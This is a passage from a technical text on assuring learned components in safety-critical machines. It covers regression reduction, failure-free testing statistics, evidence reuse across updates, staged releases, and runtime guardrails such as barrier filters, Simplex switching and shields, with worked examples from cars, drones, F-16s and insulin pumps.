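One way to reduce regressions is to penalise a new model for departing from the old one where the old one was right. Yan and colleagues do this with a method called focal distillation, which adds the following term to the loss for each training example:

$$\bigl[\alpha + \beta\, c(x_i)\bigr] \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert h_{\text{new}}(x_i) - h_{\text{old}}(x_i) \rVert^2$$

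The value $c(x_i)$ is 1 if the old model classified the example correctly and 0 otherwise. The weight $\alpha$ pulls the new outputs towards the old ones on every example, and $\beta$ strengthens that pull where the old model was right. With $\alpha$ at 1 and $\beta$ at 5, the share of newly broken cases in the plain retraining experiment fell from 6.44 to 2.35 percent, while the error rate rose only from 30.29 to 30.47 percent.

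A cruder approach, giving more weight to the examples the old model got right, reduced regressions only to 5.72 percent. On a second dataset of plant and animal photographs, it increased them from 7.77 to 11.07 percent. Averaging the outputs of 16 separately trained networks, for both the old and the new version, gave the lowest rate, 1.70 percent, but running the system this way takes about 16 times the computing power. Later researchers have tried to get the same benefit with less computing power. *ELODI* (2022) aims for a similarly low rate with a single network, and *RAGFlip* (2026) describes work by Schumann and colleagues that blends the weights of the old and new models.

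Reducing regressions can also reduce corrections. When Yan and colleagues applied focal distillation to the model with twice the data, the share of cases that the old model got right and the new one got wrong fell from 3.98 to 2.85 percent. But the error rate was 24.77 percent instead of 23.65, and the share of fixed cases works out at about 6.5 percent instead of 8.9. The method therefore avoided about 1.1 points of regressions but lost about 2.4 points of corrections. That may be acceptable in a photo library if new mistakes annoy users more than old ones. In a braking system, it is worthwhile only if the avoided regressions are much more dangerous than the errors that remain.

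Teams could instead keep both versions and send risky inputs to the old one. Sheng and Lu tried this by diverting the 10 percent of inputs that looked most likely to regress. Only one of the three model updates they tested showed a clear net gain, which was 1.8 points on a set of 164 programming problems, or about three problems. Choosing which inputs to divert is difficult because the best warning signal varied by task and by update. On multiple-choice questions, the new model's confidence was a good signal when the researchers knew which answers the old model had got right, but a poor one without that information, which nobody has in advance when the system is in use. Confidence is also an unreliable signal in image recognition, where *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that some regressions occur in cases on which the model had been confident.

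### How many trials without a failure

Comparing two versions shows which one makes fewer errors, but the better one may still be too dangerous to release. Engineers who want to bound the absolute failure rate can run the system and count failures. Suppose that each trial fails independently with probability $p$. The chance that $n$ trials all succeed is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}$$

To have 95 percent confidence that the rate is below $p$, engineers need a test so long that a system failing at rate $p$ would get through it without a failure at most 5 percent of the time:

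$$e^{-np} \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{-\ln 0.05}{p} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

For a rate below one failure in a million hours, this requires three million hours without a failure. One vehicle would have to run day and night for 342 years, but a thousand vehicles driving eight hours a day could do it in just over a year. A rate below one in a billion hours requires three billion hours, which would take a fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, a century. A single failure raises the requirement from $3/p$ to about $4.7/p$.

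Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this calculation to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Traffic in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so automated cars would have to drive

$$\frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that their fatality rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Injuries and minor crashes are more frequent, so bounds on those take far fewer miles, but engineers can't read a fatality rate off them without assuming how often a minor crash becomes a fatal one.

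Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA had made the more general argument in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They rejected two ways to avoid such enormous tests. The first is to extrapolate from the trend in failures as programmers find and fix faults, but at very low failure rates even collecting the trend takes too much testing. The second is to run several separately written programs and let them outvote a faulty one. If two programs each failed once in 100,000 hours and their failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. Butler and Finelli objected that no one can assume independence, and that confirming it by experiment takes as much testing as the method was meant to avoid. The same objection applies to multiplying a learned component's failure rate by its guardrail's.

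Later work has mostly accepted this limit. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), Zhao, Salako and colleagues start from the conclusion that demonstrating some reliability targets by testing alone would take an infeasible amount of failure-free testing. They ask how engineers can combine testing with other forms of verification. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing of software at its strictest safety level, even though it acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

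The $3/p$ rule also assumes that the trials resemble the conditions of use and that the failure rate stays constant throughout. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, point out that a change in the environment or a software update can violate the second assumption.

### What the old version's record is worth

The strictest view, held with good reason, is that an update resets the count of failure-free miles to zero. Retraining can change any output, so the earlier miles were driven by a different system. But then a team that updates often will never collect enough miles. If a fleet drives two million miles a week and receives a new model each month, each version gathers about 8.7 million miles, or 3 percent of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. The team could stop updating, but then known faults would go unfixed.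 *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) warns that leaving a system unchanged can be the greater risk when engineers have found a critical flaw or the operating environment has changed.

Lorenzo Strigini, Peter Bishop, Xingyu Zhao and others have worked on reusing some, but not all, of the evidence from an old system when assessing its replacement. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, considered the case where engineers believe the new system is better. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Proofs of Conservative Confidence Bounds on PFD, Using Claims of Improved Reliability*, derived bounds for cases where both systems have run without failure and there is evidence that the new one is at least as reliable.

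A simplified version of the argument shows how the old version's record can count. Suppose that, after seeing all the evidence, an assessor is 95 percent sure that the old version's failure rate is below the target, and 90 percent sure that the new version is no worse than the old. The chance that at least one of these claims is false is at most 15 percent, so she can be at least 85 percent sure that the new version meets the target. More failure-free miles on the old version can raise the 95 percent, but the guarantee can't exceed 90 percent without better evidence about the change itself. A longer clean record also makes "no worse than the old version" a stronger claim, so she can't simply carry over the 90 percent from before the test.

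The published method, conservative Bayesian inference, is more cautious. An ordinary Bayesian calculation starts from a prior, a full probability distribution over the possible failure rates, which an assessor can seldom justify. In the conservative method, the assessor states only a few beliefs, and the calculation finds the lowest confidence that results from any prior consistent with them.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives an example in which an automated car moves from winter to summer driving. The assessor is 80 percent sure that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000 in each season, and 90 percent sure that summer is no worse than winter. The assessor wants to show that the summer failure rate is at most one in 1,000. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter record, confidence in this claim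 is 84.4 percent. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to about 89.9 percent. In this example, 1,000 old scenarios can replace about 120 new ones, and further winter driving raises confidence by less and less.

Most of that confidence comes from the assessor's initial beliefs. Without them, the assessor would need 3,000 failure-free summer scenarios to reach 95 percent confidence under the $3/p$ rule. Here, the assessor is already 80 percent confident before the car has driven. The result is conservative only if those initial beliefs are right.

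The example also keeps the car's software fixed, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates for future work. For a change of season, an assessor can support "no worse" with weather and traffic statistics, such as the example's fall in adverse scenarios from 14 to 9 percent of driving. No equally convenient statistic exists for retraining. Engineers would have to support the claim by testing the new model, and those tests provide the least evidence about the rare conditions where a regression could do the most harm. So some of the old record can in principle still count after an update, but how much depends on a judgement that can't be made from the record alone.

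### What the tests before and during release can detect

A regression suite is a stored set of cases that every new version must pass. Engineers usually build it from past failures and situations they consider essential. It is quick to run and reliably catches the return of a known fault, but it can't reveal a regression in conditions that the stored cases don't cover. A pass on 3,000 cases supports a claim that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 only if the cases are a random sample of real use and the developers have not tuned the model to them. A suite made of old failures is not a random sample, and after several rounds of fixes the developers have probably tuned the model to it.

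Testing a retrained model on each scenario separately shows where it has become worse, even if its average result has improved. In the earlier example of people pushing bicycles at night, the version with fewer total errors was wrong on 90 of the 100 rare images, which only a separate result for those images would show. The National Academies committee wants public test sets to be divided by scenario, with the severity of harm given for each, so that developers can keep the risk below a limit even when the mix of scenarios changes.

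Separate results need many more tests. To bound the failure rate in each of 100 scenarios below one in 1,000 takes about 300,000 failure-free trials. And if the results are to give an overall failure rate, engineers must also know how often each scenario occurs:

$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_i w_i \, p_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the share of driving that falls in scenario $i$, and $p_i$ is the failure rate in that scenario. Zhao and colleagues note in their 2025 paper that a team can cover every scenario on its list and still not know the remaining risk. The team may also spend its effort on faults that hardly ever cause a failure. They cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60 percent of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Testing through ordinary driving finds fewer faults, but tends to find the ones that occur often.

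Any stored set will lack some conditions, so engineers can also run the new model in working vehicles. It receives the same sensor data as the old model, and the car records its outputs without acting on them. This tests the new model on current conditions in their real proportions. To compare the versions, people need to label only the cases where the outputs differ, because when the outputs match, both models are right or both are wrong. At the 10.4 percent disagreement between Yan and colleagues' two networks, people would still have to label 104,000 of every million images. The comparison also can't detect errors that both versions share, so it can't establish an absolute failure rate.

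Silent running is also limited because the old model is still driving. If the new model would have braked, the recording does not show whether the driver behind would have stopped in time. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, discuss the same problem for safety monitors. Later sensor records can show whether a decision was right if it does not affect what happens next. Otherwise, analysts have to reconstruct the events that would have followed, and the answer depends on their simulation.

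In a staged release, the new model takes control in a small part of the fleet first, and the team expands its use only if no serious failure appears. Salako and Muhammad describe a method by Bishop and colleagues that ties each expansion to a cautious estimate of the chance of failure-free operation over a limited period ahead. A simpler calculation shows why the limit on the period matters. If an assessor initially treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then after $n$ trials without a failure, the chance that the next $m$ will also succeed is

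$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

After 100,000 failure-free hours, this calculation gives a 91 percent chance of no failures in another 10,000 hours, but only a 10 percent chance of none in another 900,000. Its assumption about the starting probabilities is pessimistic for a system that has already passed many tests, and Bishop and colleagues use prior evidence to get better bounds. With either calculation, a team can justify a modest expansion long before it can justify releasing the model to everyone.

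A staged release can reveal failures that depend on the new model's own actions, which silent running misses. It exposes people to those failures, however, and a small stage catches only frequent ones. If a regression causes a crash once in 100,000 miles on average, a stage of one million miles will almost certainly reveal it. If it causes one in ten million miles, the chance is

$$1 - e^{-0.1} \approx 9.5\%$$

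The records must also count missed dangers separately from false alarms. Salako and Muhammad show that when logs combine the two, assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to be cautious. Since nine in ten of those rarer regressions would pass the trial stage unnoticed, the team has to keep collecting these records after the full release and keep the old version ready to reinstall.

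## Guardrails that limit what the component may command

Even a careful staged release puts an imperfect model in control of a machine. Engineers can reduce the harm it might do by restricting its commands, which are the numbers it sends to brakes, steering, motors or pumps. This kind of guardrail checks whether the machine could still stay out of danger after carrying out a command, without checking whether the model has interpreted the scene correctly.

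### Limits on a single number

The simplest guardrail is a fixed range. *Planning for Mistakes*, a textbook chapter on designing software around unreliable models, counts hard-coded ranges of acceptable values among the usual guardrails. If a car's steering angle must stay between −30 and 30 degrees, one line of code enforces it:

$$u = \max\bigl(u_{\min},\ \min(u_{\max},\ u_{\text{learned}})\bigr)$$

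Here $u_{\text{learned}}$ is the component's command, $u_{\min}$ and $u_{\max}$ are the ends of the range, and $u$ is the command that reaches the steering. A command of 50 degrees becomes 30, and a command of 12 stays at 12. Engineers call this clamping. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) also describes smooth clamps, such as the hyperbolic tangent, which approach the limit gradually. Some of the more advanced guardrails need that smoothness, but a smooth clamp also alters commands that were acceptable. With a range of −1 to 1, the hyperbolic tangent turns 0.5 into 0.46.

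A rate limit restricts how far a command may move from the previous one. Suppose the steering angle may change by at most 2 degrees per step, at ten steps a second. If the angle is 1 degree and the component suddenly outputs 20, the wheels turn only to 3 degrees, so a glitch that lasts one step has little effect. But if a child has run into the road and 20 degrees is the correct angle, the wheels take a full second to reach it.

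Fixed limits can cause harm as well as prevent it. Uber's cap on braking, for example, ruled out the hard stop that the car needed in Tempe. A single limit also can't suit every situation, because 15 m/s is fine on an empty road but not ten metres behind a stopped lorry.

### Limits that depend on the state

A better speed limit takes account of the free distance ahead. A car can stop in time if

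$$v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2b} \le d$$

where $v$ is its speed, $\tau$ is the delay before the brakes act, $b$ is the deceleration once they do, and $d$ is the distance to the nearest obstacle. The first term is the distance covered during the delay, and the second is the distance covered while braking. With a delay of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 6 m/s², a car at 15 m/s needs 7.5 + 18.75 = 26.25 metres. If only 20 metres are free, the guardrail has to cap the speed at

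$$v_{\max} = -b\tau + \sqrt{b^2\tau^2 + 2bd} = -3 + \sqrt{249} \approx 12.8 \text{ m/s}$$

The cap has to take effect early, because a car already doing 15 m/s with 20 metres free has broken the rule, and no command can undo that. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish between states that satisfy a limit now and states from which the system can go on satisfying it. In their example, a car heading for a wall at 100 miles per hour from two feet away has not hit it yet but will. A safe set contains only states from which some available sequence of commands keeps the system inside the set indefinitely, and a guardrail must prevent the system from leaving it.

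The right limit also depends on the machine. A fixed-wing drone can't stop in the air, and below its stall speed the wings can't carry its weight. In a level turn the wings also have to pull the drone sideways, so the stall speed rises to $V_0/\sqrt{\cos\varphi}$, where $V_0$ is the stall speed in straight, level flight and $\varphi$ is the bank angle. The radius of the turn is $v^2/(g\tan\varphi)$, where $v$ is the drone's speed and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity.

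A hypothetical drone stalls at 12 m/s in level flight and must stay 20 percent above its stall speed. At 18 m/s it can bank to about 50 degrees and turn within 28 metres. At 15 m/s it can bank to only about 23 degrees and needs 54 metres. If the drone is flying straight towards an exclusion zone, slowing from 18 to 15 m/s therefore nearly doubles the room it needs to turn away. An engineer who copied the car's rule of slowing down near an obstacle would make this drone more dangerous. Checking the minimum speed and the zone's boundary separately isn't enough either. At 15 m/s and 40 metres from the boundary, the drone satisfies both limits but can't complete a level turn in time unless it speeds up first.

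### Choosing the nearest safe command

Once engineers have a safe set, they can let the learned component do what it likes well inside the set and correct its commands near the edge. A safety filter does this by choosing the command closest to the learned one that keeps the system in the set. The most common version uses a control barrier function, written here as $B$:

$$u = \arg\min_{u' \in U} \lVert u' - u_{\text{learned}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla B(x) \cdot \bigl(f(x) + g(x)\,u'\bigr) \ge -\gamma\, B(x)$$

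The state $x$ lists the quantities that matter, such as speed and free distance, and $U$ contains the commands that the hardware can carry out. $u'$ is a candidate command, and $\arg\min$ picks the candidate with the smallest squared distance from $u_{\text{learned}}$. $f(x)$ is the rate at which the state changes without any command, and $g(x)\,u'$ is the effect of the command (this $g$ is not gravity). $B(x)$ is the safety margin, which is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. The gradient $\nabla B(x)$ measures how the margin responds to each part of the state, so the left side of the condition is the rate at which the margin changes. The positive constant $\gamma$ sets how fast the margin may shrink. The allowed rate falls as the margin gets smaller and reaches zero at the edge of the safe set.

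For the car, the margin is the free distance minus the stopping distance:

$$B = d - v\tau - \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

The free distance shrinks at rate $v$, and the command $u$ is an acceleration. Putting these into the condition gives

$$u \le \frac{\gamma B - v}{\tau + v/b}$$

On the edge of the set, where $B = 0$, the required braking is $v/(\tau + v/b)$. This is always less than $b$, so the filter never requires harder braking than the car can deliver. Hobbs and colleagues consider it essential to check this, because a filter with no permissible command left can't keep the system safe.

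The table shows the acceleration that a car at 12 m/s would receive if the learned component commanded it to speed up at 2 m/s². The delay and deceleration are the same as before.

| Free distance | Margin $B$ | Command with $\gamma = 1$ per second | Command with $\gamma = 5$ per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 12 m | 0 | 2 m/s² |
| 20 m | 2 m | −4 m/s² | −0.8 m/s² |
| 18 m | 0 m | −4.8 m/s² | −4.8 m/s² |

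The filter intervenes early and gently with the smaller $\gamma$, whereas with the larger one it intervenes later and then brakes much harder within two metres. Engineers can choose either, or replace $\gamma B$ with another function that rises with $B$ and is zero at zero. Finding a suitable $B$ is harder. The car has only two state variables and a formula from school physics, but Hobbs and colleagues note that the methods for computing safe sets generally don't scale to complex systems with many variables. The sets these methods produce may also be much smaller than necessary.

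### Switching to a fallback

Engineers can have a fallback controller take over from the component instead of correcting its commands. Lui Sha and colleagues developed this design, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. An untrusted controller normally runs the machine, and a monitor checks whether the fallback could still recover the machine after the next command. If not, a switch gives control to the fallback, which is simple enough for engineers to verify. The drone standard F3269, ASTM's *Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2021), uses the same parts under different names and adds an input manager that checks sensor data before the monitor uses them. The standard applies to any function that has not gone through aviation's accepted assurance practices, and one of its worked examples is a machine-learning autopilot.

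The monitor checks each command by predicting the car's state one step ahead. Suppose the car is doing 12 m/s with 20 metres free ahead, and the learned component keeps commanding an acceleration of 2 m/s². For simplicity, assume that every command takes effect immediately, but that the stopping distance still includes the half-second delay as a reserve. After a tenth of a second, the car would be doing 12.2 m/s with 18.8 metres free. It would need 18.5 metres to stop, so the monitor accepts the command. One step later, the car would be doing 12.4 m/s with 17.6 metres free, but would need 19.0 metres to stop. The monitor rejects that command, and the fallback brakes at the full 6 m/s².

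After 0.4 seconds of braking, another acceleration would pass the check, so the car would speed up for a tenth of a second and then brake hard again. This rapid alternation, called chatter, wears out machinery and frightens passengers. Hobbs and colleagues describe a latched design that prevents chatter by keeping the fallback in control until a separate release condition is met, for example that the car has stopped or a person has checked it.

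The switch has to act while recovery is still possible, so engineers set the trigger threshold far enough inside the true limit to leave time for recovery. The 2017 edition of ASTM's standard divides this time into the delay in processing sensor data, the delay in deciding, the delay before the fallback starts to move the aircraft, and the manoeuvre itself. In the braking rule, $\tau$ covers the delays and $v^2/(2b)$ covers the manoeuvre. The 2021 edition adds that such a system covers only the conditions that both the monitor and a fallback can handle. If the monitor can detect ice on a wing but no fallback can fly with it, the guarantee doesn't cover icing.

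F-16 fighters have carried a system of this kind since 2014, although the controller it guards is a human pilot, not a learned component. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) continually predicts the path the aircraft would take in a recovery manoeuvre. If that path would come within a set buffer of the terrain, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g, and his aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The aircraft had descended at an average of more than 900 feet per second, so at that rate another half-second of delay would have used up 450 feet. The designers could not simply enlarge the buffer, because a system that intervened too early would get in the way of alert pilots.

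Auto GCAS simulates its own fallback instead of storing a map of every safe state. If the simulated recovery works, the present state is safe. Such simulations are practical for complicated machines whose safe sets nobody can calculate in advance, but they become less accurate the further ahead they run. They also relax the original Simplex design's requirement for a verified fallback. If the monitor has verified a recovery path for the present state, the fallback can follow it even when it fails to find a new one a moment later. Engineers can then use an unverified fallback, even a neural network, to propose recovery paths, provided they have verified the software that checks those paths.

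Engineers disagree about which design is better. Hobbs and colleagues associate chatter with switching and describe barrier filters as smooth. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) lists chatter among the problems of barrier filters, along with the computation needed to solve an optimisation problem at every step. Both descriptions may be accurate, since a filter that is smooth in theory still recalculates its command at intervals on a real computer. The 2026 paper also considers blending, in which control passes gradually from one controller to the other, and finds it hard to verify. Another option is to calculate every state the system could reach under disturbance, but this takes a lot of computing, and the calculated region tends to grow larger than the true one at each step, which makes the guardrail too cautious. The paper favours Simplex for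 machines with little computing power and tight deadlines.

The safety argument for these filters and switches depends on the machine's physics and the fallback, not on the network's weights. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers therefore need not repeat the verification when the main controller changes. The list of fake company names in the expense-receipt example was not independent of the model in this way. But a retrained model may run into its limits more often than the old one did. ASTM's 2017 edition treats repeated use of the fallback in a single flight as a possible sign that the main function is not working properly.

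### Shields built from a written rule

Some safety rules, such as "the doors never open while the train is moving", concern the order of events. In 2018, Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues showed how software can automatically build a guardrail, which they called a shield, from such a rule. They used it with reinforcement learning, in which a component tries actions and learns from rewards. Developers can also discourage dangerous actions by subtracting from the reward, but, as Hobbs and colleagues note, this does not guarantee safety once the system is in use.

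To build a shield, engineers write the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal notation for what must always or never happen. They also write a simplified model of everything the environment might do after each action. Software then treats the problem as a game against the worst possible environment. It deletes every state that breaks the rule, then every state in which every available action could lead to a deleted one, and repeats the second step until there are no more states to delete. In the remaining states, the shield permits only actions that cannot lead to a deleted state. It can either give the component a list of permitted actions before each choice or replace a forbidden action after the component chooses it.

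Suppose a shield must keep a drone out of an exclusion zone. The drone moves along a row of cells numbered by their distance from the zone, which is at cell 0. In each step it can move one cell closer, hover or move one cell away, and the wind may then push it one cell closer.

| Drone's cell | Permitted actions | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Move away | Hovering could let the wind push it into the zone |
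| 2 | Hover or move away | Moving closer could put it in the zone |
| 3 or more | Any | The worst outcome is cell 1, from which moving away is safe |

If the wind can push the drone two cells in a step, a drone in cell 1 could end up in the zone even if it moves away, so the software deletes cell 1. A drone in cell 2 could end up in cell 1 even if it moves away, so the software deletes cell 2 as well, and so on until no cell is left. The engineers therefore learn before the drone flies that no shield exists for that wind. If they had assumed the weaker wind, the software would have produced a shield and a correct proof that did not apply to the real weather.

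The number of states also grows quickly. A space of 100 by 100 cells with 20 heights has 200,000 positions. Adding ten battery levels makes two million states, and adding a second drone's position makes 400 billion. Engineers therefore have to simplify the model, and each simplification may introduce another difference between the model and the real world.

### A neural network that doses insulin

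An artificial pancreas measures a diabetic person's blood sugar and controls an insulin pump. Too much insulin can cause unconsciousness or death within hours, so a limit on the dose is an obvious guardrail. The limit should depend on the state, as it does for the car. With invented numbers, suppose that each unit of insulin lowers a patient's blood sugar by 40 mg/dL, that the level is now 180, that 1.5 units from earlier doses have still to act, and that the level must not fall below 80. The largest permissible dose is

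$$\frac{180 - 80}{40} - 1.5 = 1.0 \text{ unit}$$

If the network's output is 2 units, the pump gives 1. If the sensor reads 180 when the true level is 130, the permitted dose would lower the patient's level to 30, which is life-threatening.

Boris Kovatchev and colleagues at the University of Virginia ran the first clinical trial in which a neural network delivered insulin automatically. *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (University of Virginia, 2024) describes how 15 adults with type 1 diabetes used the network and a conventional algorithm in 20-hour sessions at a hotel. Their blood sugar was in the target range 86 percent of the time with the network and 87 percent with the conventional algorithm. The network needed about a sixth as much computation as the conventional algorithm.

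These results are encouraging for the network but provide little evidence about guardrails. The trial's registration, copied on trials.co, describes the network as an implementation of an established controller, the same one used as the comparison, so a good imitation should produce similar results. The university's account does not describe any dose limits around the network, so it does not show how much of the safety came from the network and how much from limits. The trial was also short, with 15 people for 20 hours each, or about 300 hours in total. Even if no serious event occurred, the $3/p$ rule would only show that the rate was below about one in 100 hours.

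Pryor and colleagues later had six adults use a much smaller network at home for a week. The protocol for what appears to be this trial is *Safety and Feasibility Testing of a Smaller Network Version of AIDANET* (October 2024). According to *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of randomised trials, the network took up 11 kilobytes instead of about 3,500. The participants' average blood sugar was 161 mg/dL, against 168 in a week on their usual commercial systems, but with only six people that difference could easily be due to chance.

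The researchers also compared the network's doses with those of the original algorithm. Ninety-nine percent were within 0.0317 units, and there were no differences when blood sugar was below 70 mg/dL, where extra insulin is most dangerous. This is good evidence that the network closely imitated the algorithm under the conditions of the trial. But if the pump doses every five minutes, the remaining 1 percent is about three doses a day, and the 99 percent figure doesn't show how wrong those could be. A dose cap limits how large they can be, and even a small pump can run the line or two of arithmetic it requires.

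### What the guarantee assumes

Barrier filters, Simplex and shields have mathematical proofs, but each proof applies to a model of the machine. In *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2021), Luckcuck calls the difference between such models and the real world the reality gap, and considers the operating environment arguably the biggest external challenge in verifying autonomous systems. The braking rule shows how much a modest gap can matter. A car that obeys the cap of 12.8 m/s with 20 metres free should stop just short of the obstacle. The table shows what happens when one assumption at a time is wrong.

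| What differs from the model | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| The road is wet and the car brakes at 4 m/s², not 6 | 7.4 m/s |
| The obstacle is 17 metres away, not 20 | 6.0 m/s |
| The brakes act after 1 second, not 0.5 | 8.8 m/s |
| Someone steps out 10 metres ahead | 11.0 m/s |

Engineers can calculate the cap from the worst values they expect. Assuming a deceleration of 4 m/s², a distance error of 3 metres and a delay of 1 second protects against the first three rows, even if all of them happen together. But it limits the car to 8.3 m/s instead of 12.8, even on dry roads. Planning for someone to step out at any moment would slow the car much more, so engineers usually have to assume something about how other people behave.

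A wrong measurement can also make the fallback itself dangerous. Hobbs and colleagues mention that Auto GCAS must not roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground after a navigation failure. Its designers added checks on the incoming data and disabled automatic recovery whenever a supporting subsystem has failed. They also disabled it during landing and aerial refuelling, so it offers no protection then.

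The fallback must also put the system in a safe state. A car can usually stop safely, but not on a railway crossing. A fixed-wing drone can circle in clear air, but only until its fuel or battery runs out. An insulin pump can stop dosing for a while, but a person with type 1 diabetes becomes dangerously ill after too long without insulin. When the fallback is safe only for a limited time, a person or another system has to take over before that time runs out.

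Limits can also conflict. If an aircraft is about to hit the ground and also about to leave its permitted area, a system with a separate guardrail for each danger may pull up first and cross the boundary. Hobbs and colleagues describe integrated designs that search for a manoeuvre satisfying both limits, but these cost much more and take much longer to develop.

Even if all these assumptions hold, a command within the limits can be wrong. The braking rule sets a maximum speed but no minimum, so it doesn't prevent ghost braking. Similarly, a cap on insulin doses allows a dose of zero even when the patient needs insulin. Engineers can add limits to prevent such errors, but only for the cases they think of.

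The braking rule also depends on the distance $d$. If the learned recogniser supplies it and misses a pedestrian, the guardrail receives the distance to the next object behind her, perhaps 80 metres away. The car's speed is then well within the cap, and the guardrail lets it drive on. The guardrail can catch this error only if the distance comes from a source that does not share the recogniser's mistake.

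## Guardrails that check outputs against ground truth

A guardrail with an independent source of ground truth can do more than limit a car's speed, because it can test whether the learned component's output is correct. But such a source seems to make the learned component unnecessary, since a car that had the right answer while driving could use it directly.

Often, though, ground truth is available for only part of the operating domain. An aircraft on approach could use GPS to calculate where the runway should appear in the camera image, as Chigot and colleagues did when labelling their photographs, and compare the result with the output of a learned runway detector. But the aircraft needs the detector mainly when GPS fails or is jammed, and the check is unavailable then. Comparisons made while GPS is working still show how often the detector is wrong under those conditions.

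Checking an answer can also be much easier than finding one. Suppose a network proposes a route of 200 short legs through mountains, with three possible headings for each leg. There are about 10⁹⁵ possible routes, but software can check the proposed route by comparing each of its 200 legs with the recorded height of the ground.

Ground truth may also become available after the model's output but early enough to correct it. Suppose camera software labels an object 80 metres ahead as a drifting plastic bag, and the car's lidar can't confirm that the object is solid until it is 40 metres away. At 15 m/s, with the same half-second delay and 6 m/s² braking as before, the car needs 26.25 metres to stop, which leaves about 14 metres, or 0.9 seconds, to spare. At 25 m/s it needs about 65 metres, so the same correction can only reduce the speed of the collision.

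### A second sensor

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) describes a factory robot that must not collide with people. Its guardrail compares the robot's braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle that a laser detects. This works without a recogniser because it is acceptable for the robot to stop for any obstacle. A car's emergency braking, however, has to treat a pedestrian differently from a moving vehicle, and a simple laser signal doesn't distinguish them. A laser can therefore reveal that a recogniser has missed an obstacle, but not that it has mistaken a person for a post.

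Among the methods that Ferreira and colleagues review, one by Zhou and colleagues uses lidar to check software that labels every pixel of a camera image. A mismatch between the labelled shapes and those measured by lidar indicates an error. Ramanagopal and colleagues instead compared nearly identical images from two cameras. When their detector found an object in only one image, they treated the difference as a possible miss. This needs no expensive new sensor, but it can't reveal a person the detector misses in both images.

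The survey describes checks against ground truth as very powerful for tasks that involve geometry and inadequate for pure classification. In medicine, the independent measurement is often a biopsy, which takes days. Doctors normally order a biopsy only after someone notices something suspicious, so it can expose a false report of a tumour but rarely reveals a tumour that was missed.

Engineers also have to decide what the car does when the sensors disagree. Suppose a camera system misses 1 percent of pedestrians, a radar misses 2 percent, and the misses are independent. If either sensor can trigger the brakes, the car misses 0.02 percent of pedestrians, but it also brakes for both sensors' false alarms. If both sensors have to agree, which is the rule SMIRK uses, the car misses about 3 percent.

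### Maps and physical laws

A surveyed map can reveal that a recogniser has missed a permanent stop sign, even if a branch hides the sign from the camera, but it won't include a temporary sign that road workers put up this morning. Luckcuck warns that a pre-built model of the environment can become unreliable if nobody updates the model when the environment changes. A terrain database has the same weakness. It shows that a planned descent leads into a hillside, but it doesn't show a crane put up on the hill since the last survey.

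Both also depend on knowing where the vehicle is. On a 30-degree slope, a position error of 100 metres changes the recorded ground height by about 58 metres. The altitude check may then pass an aircraft that is too low, even though the database is correct.

Physical laws don't go out of date, but they usually rule out only some wrong answers. For an upright object facing the camera, the real height is approximately

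$$H = \frac{Z s}{f}$$

where $Z$ is the distance, $s$ is the object's height in the image and $f$ is the camera's focal length, both in pixels. Suppose a recogniser reports a pedestrian 90 pixels tall, the lidar measures 50 metres, and the focal length is 1,000 pixels. The "pedestrian" is then 4.5 metres tall and is perhaps a figure on an advertising hoarding. A life-size figure on the back of a bus would pass the test.

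Other checks use the fact that objects persist. Ferreira and colleagues describe a monitor by Kang and colleagues that looks for flickering, in which a detected object keeps appearing and disappearing between video frames. Another, by Chen and colleagues, learns how labels normally change over time and how large objects usually are in each part of the image. Such a check would have had many inconsistencies to flag in the Tempe crash, although it could not have supplied the right label. Consistency checks also fail to catch a recogniser that misses the same person in every frame.

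### A person as the check

When no instrument can check an output, engineers often leave the decision to a person. Ferreira and colleagues note that many systems return control to a human driver when a monitor detects an error. They add that this can be hazardous when the driver must react quickly; the operator in Tempe had about a second to do so.

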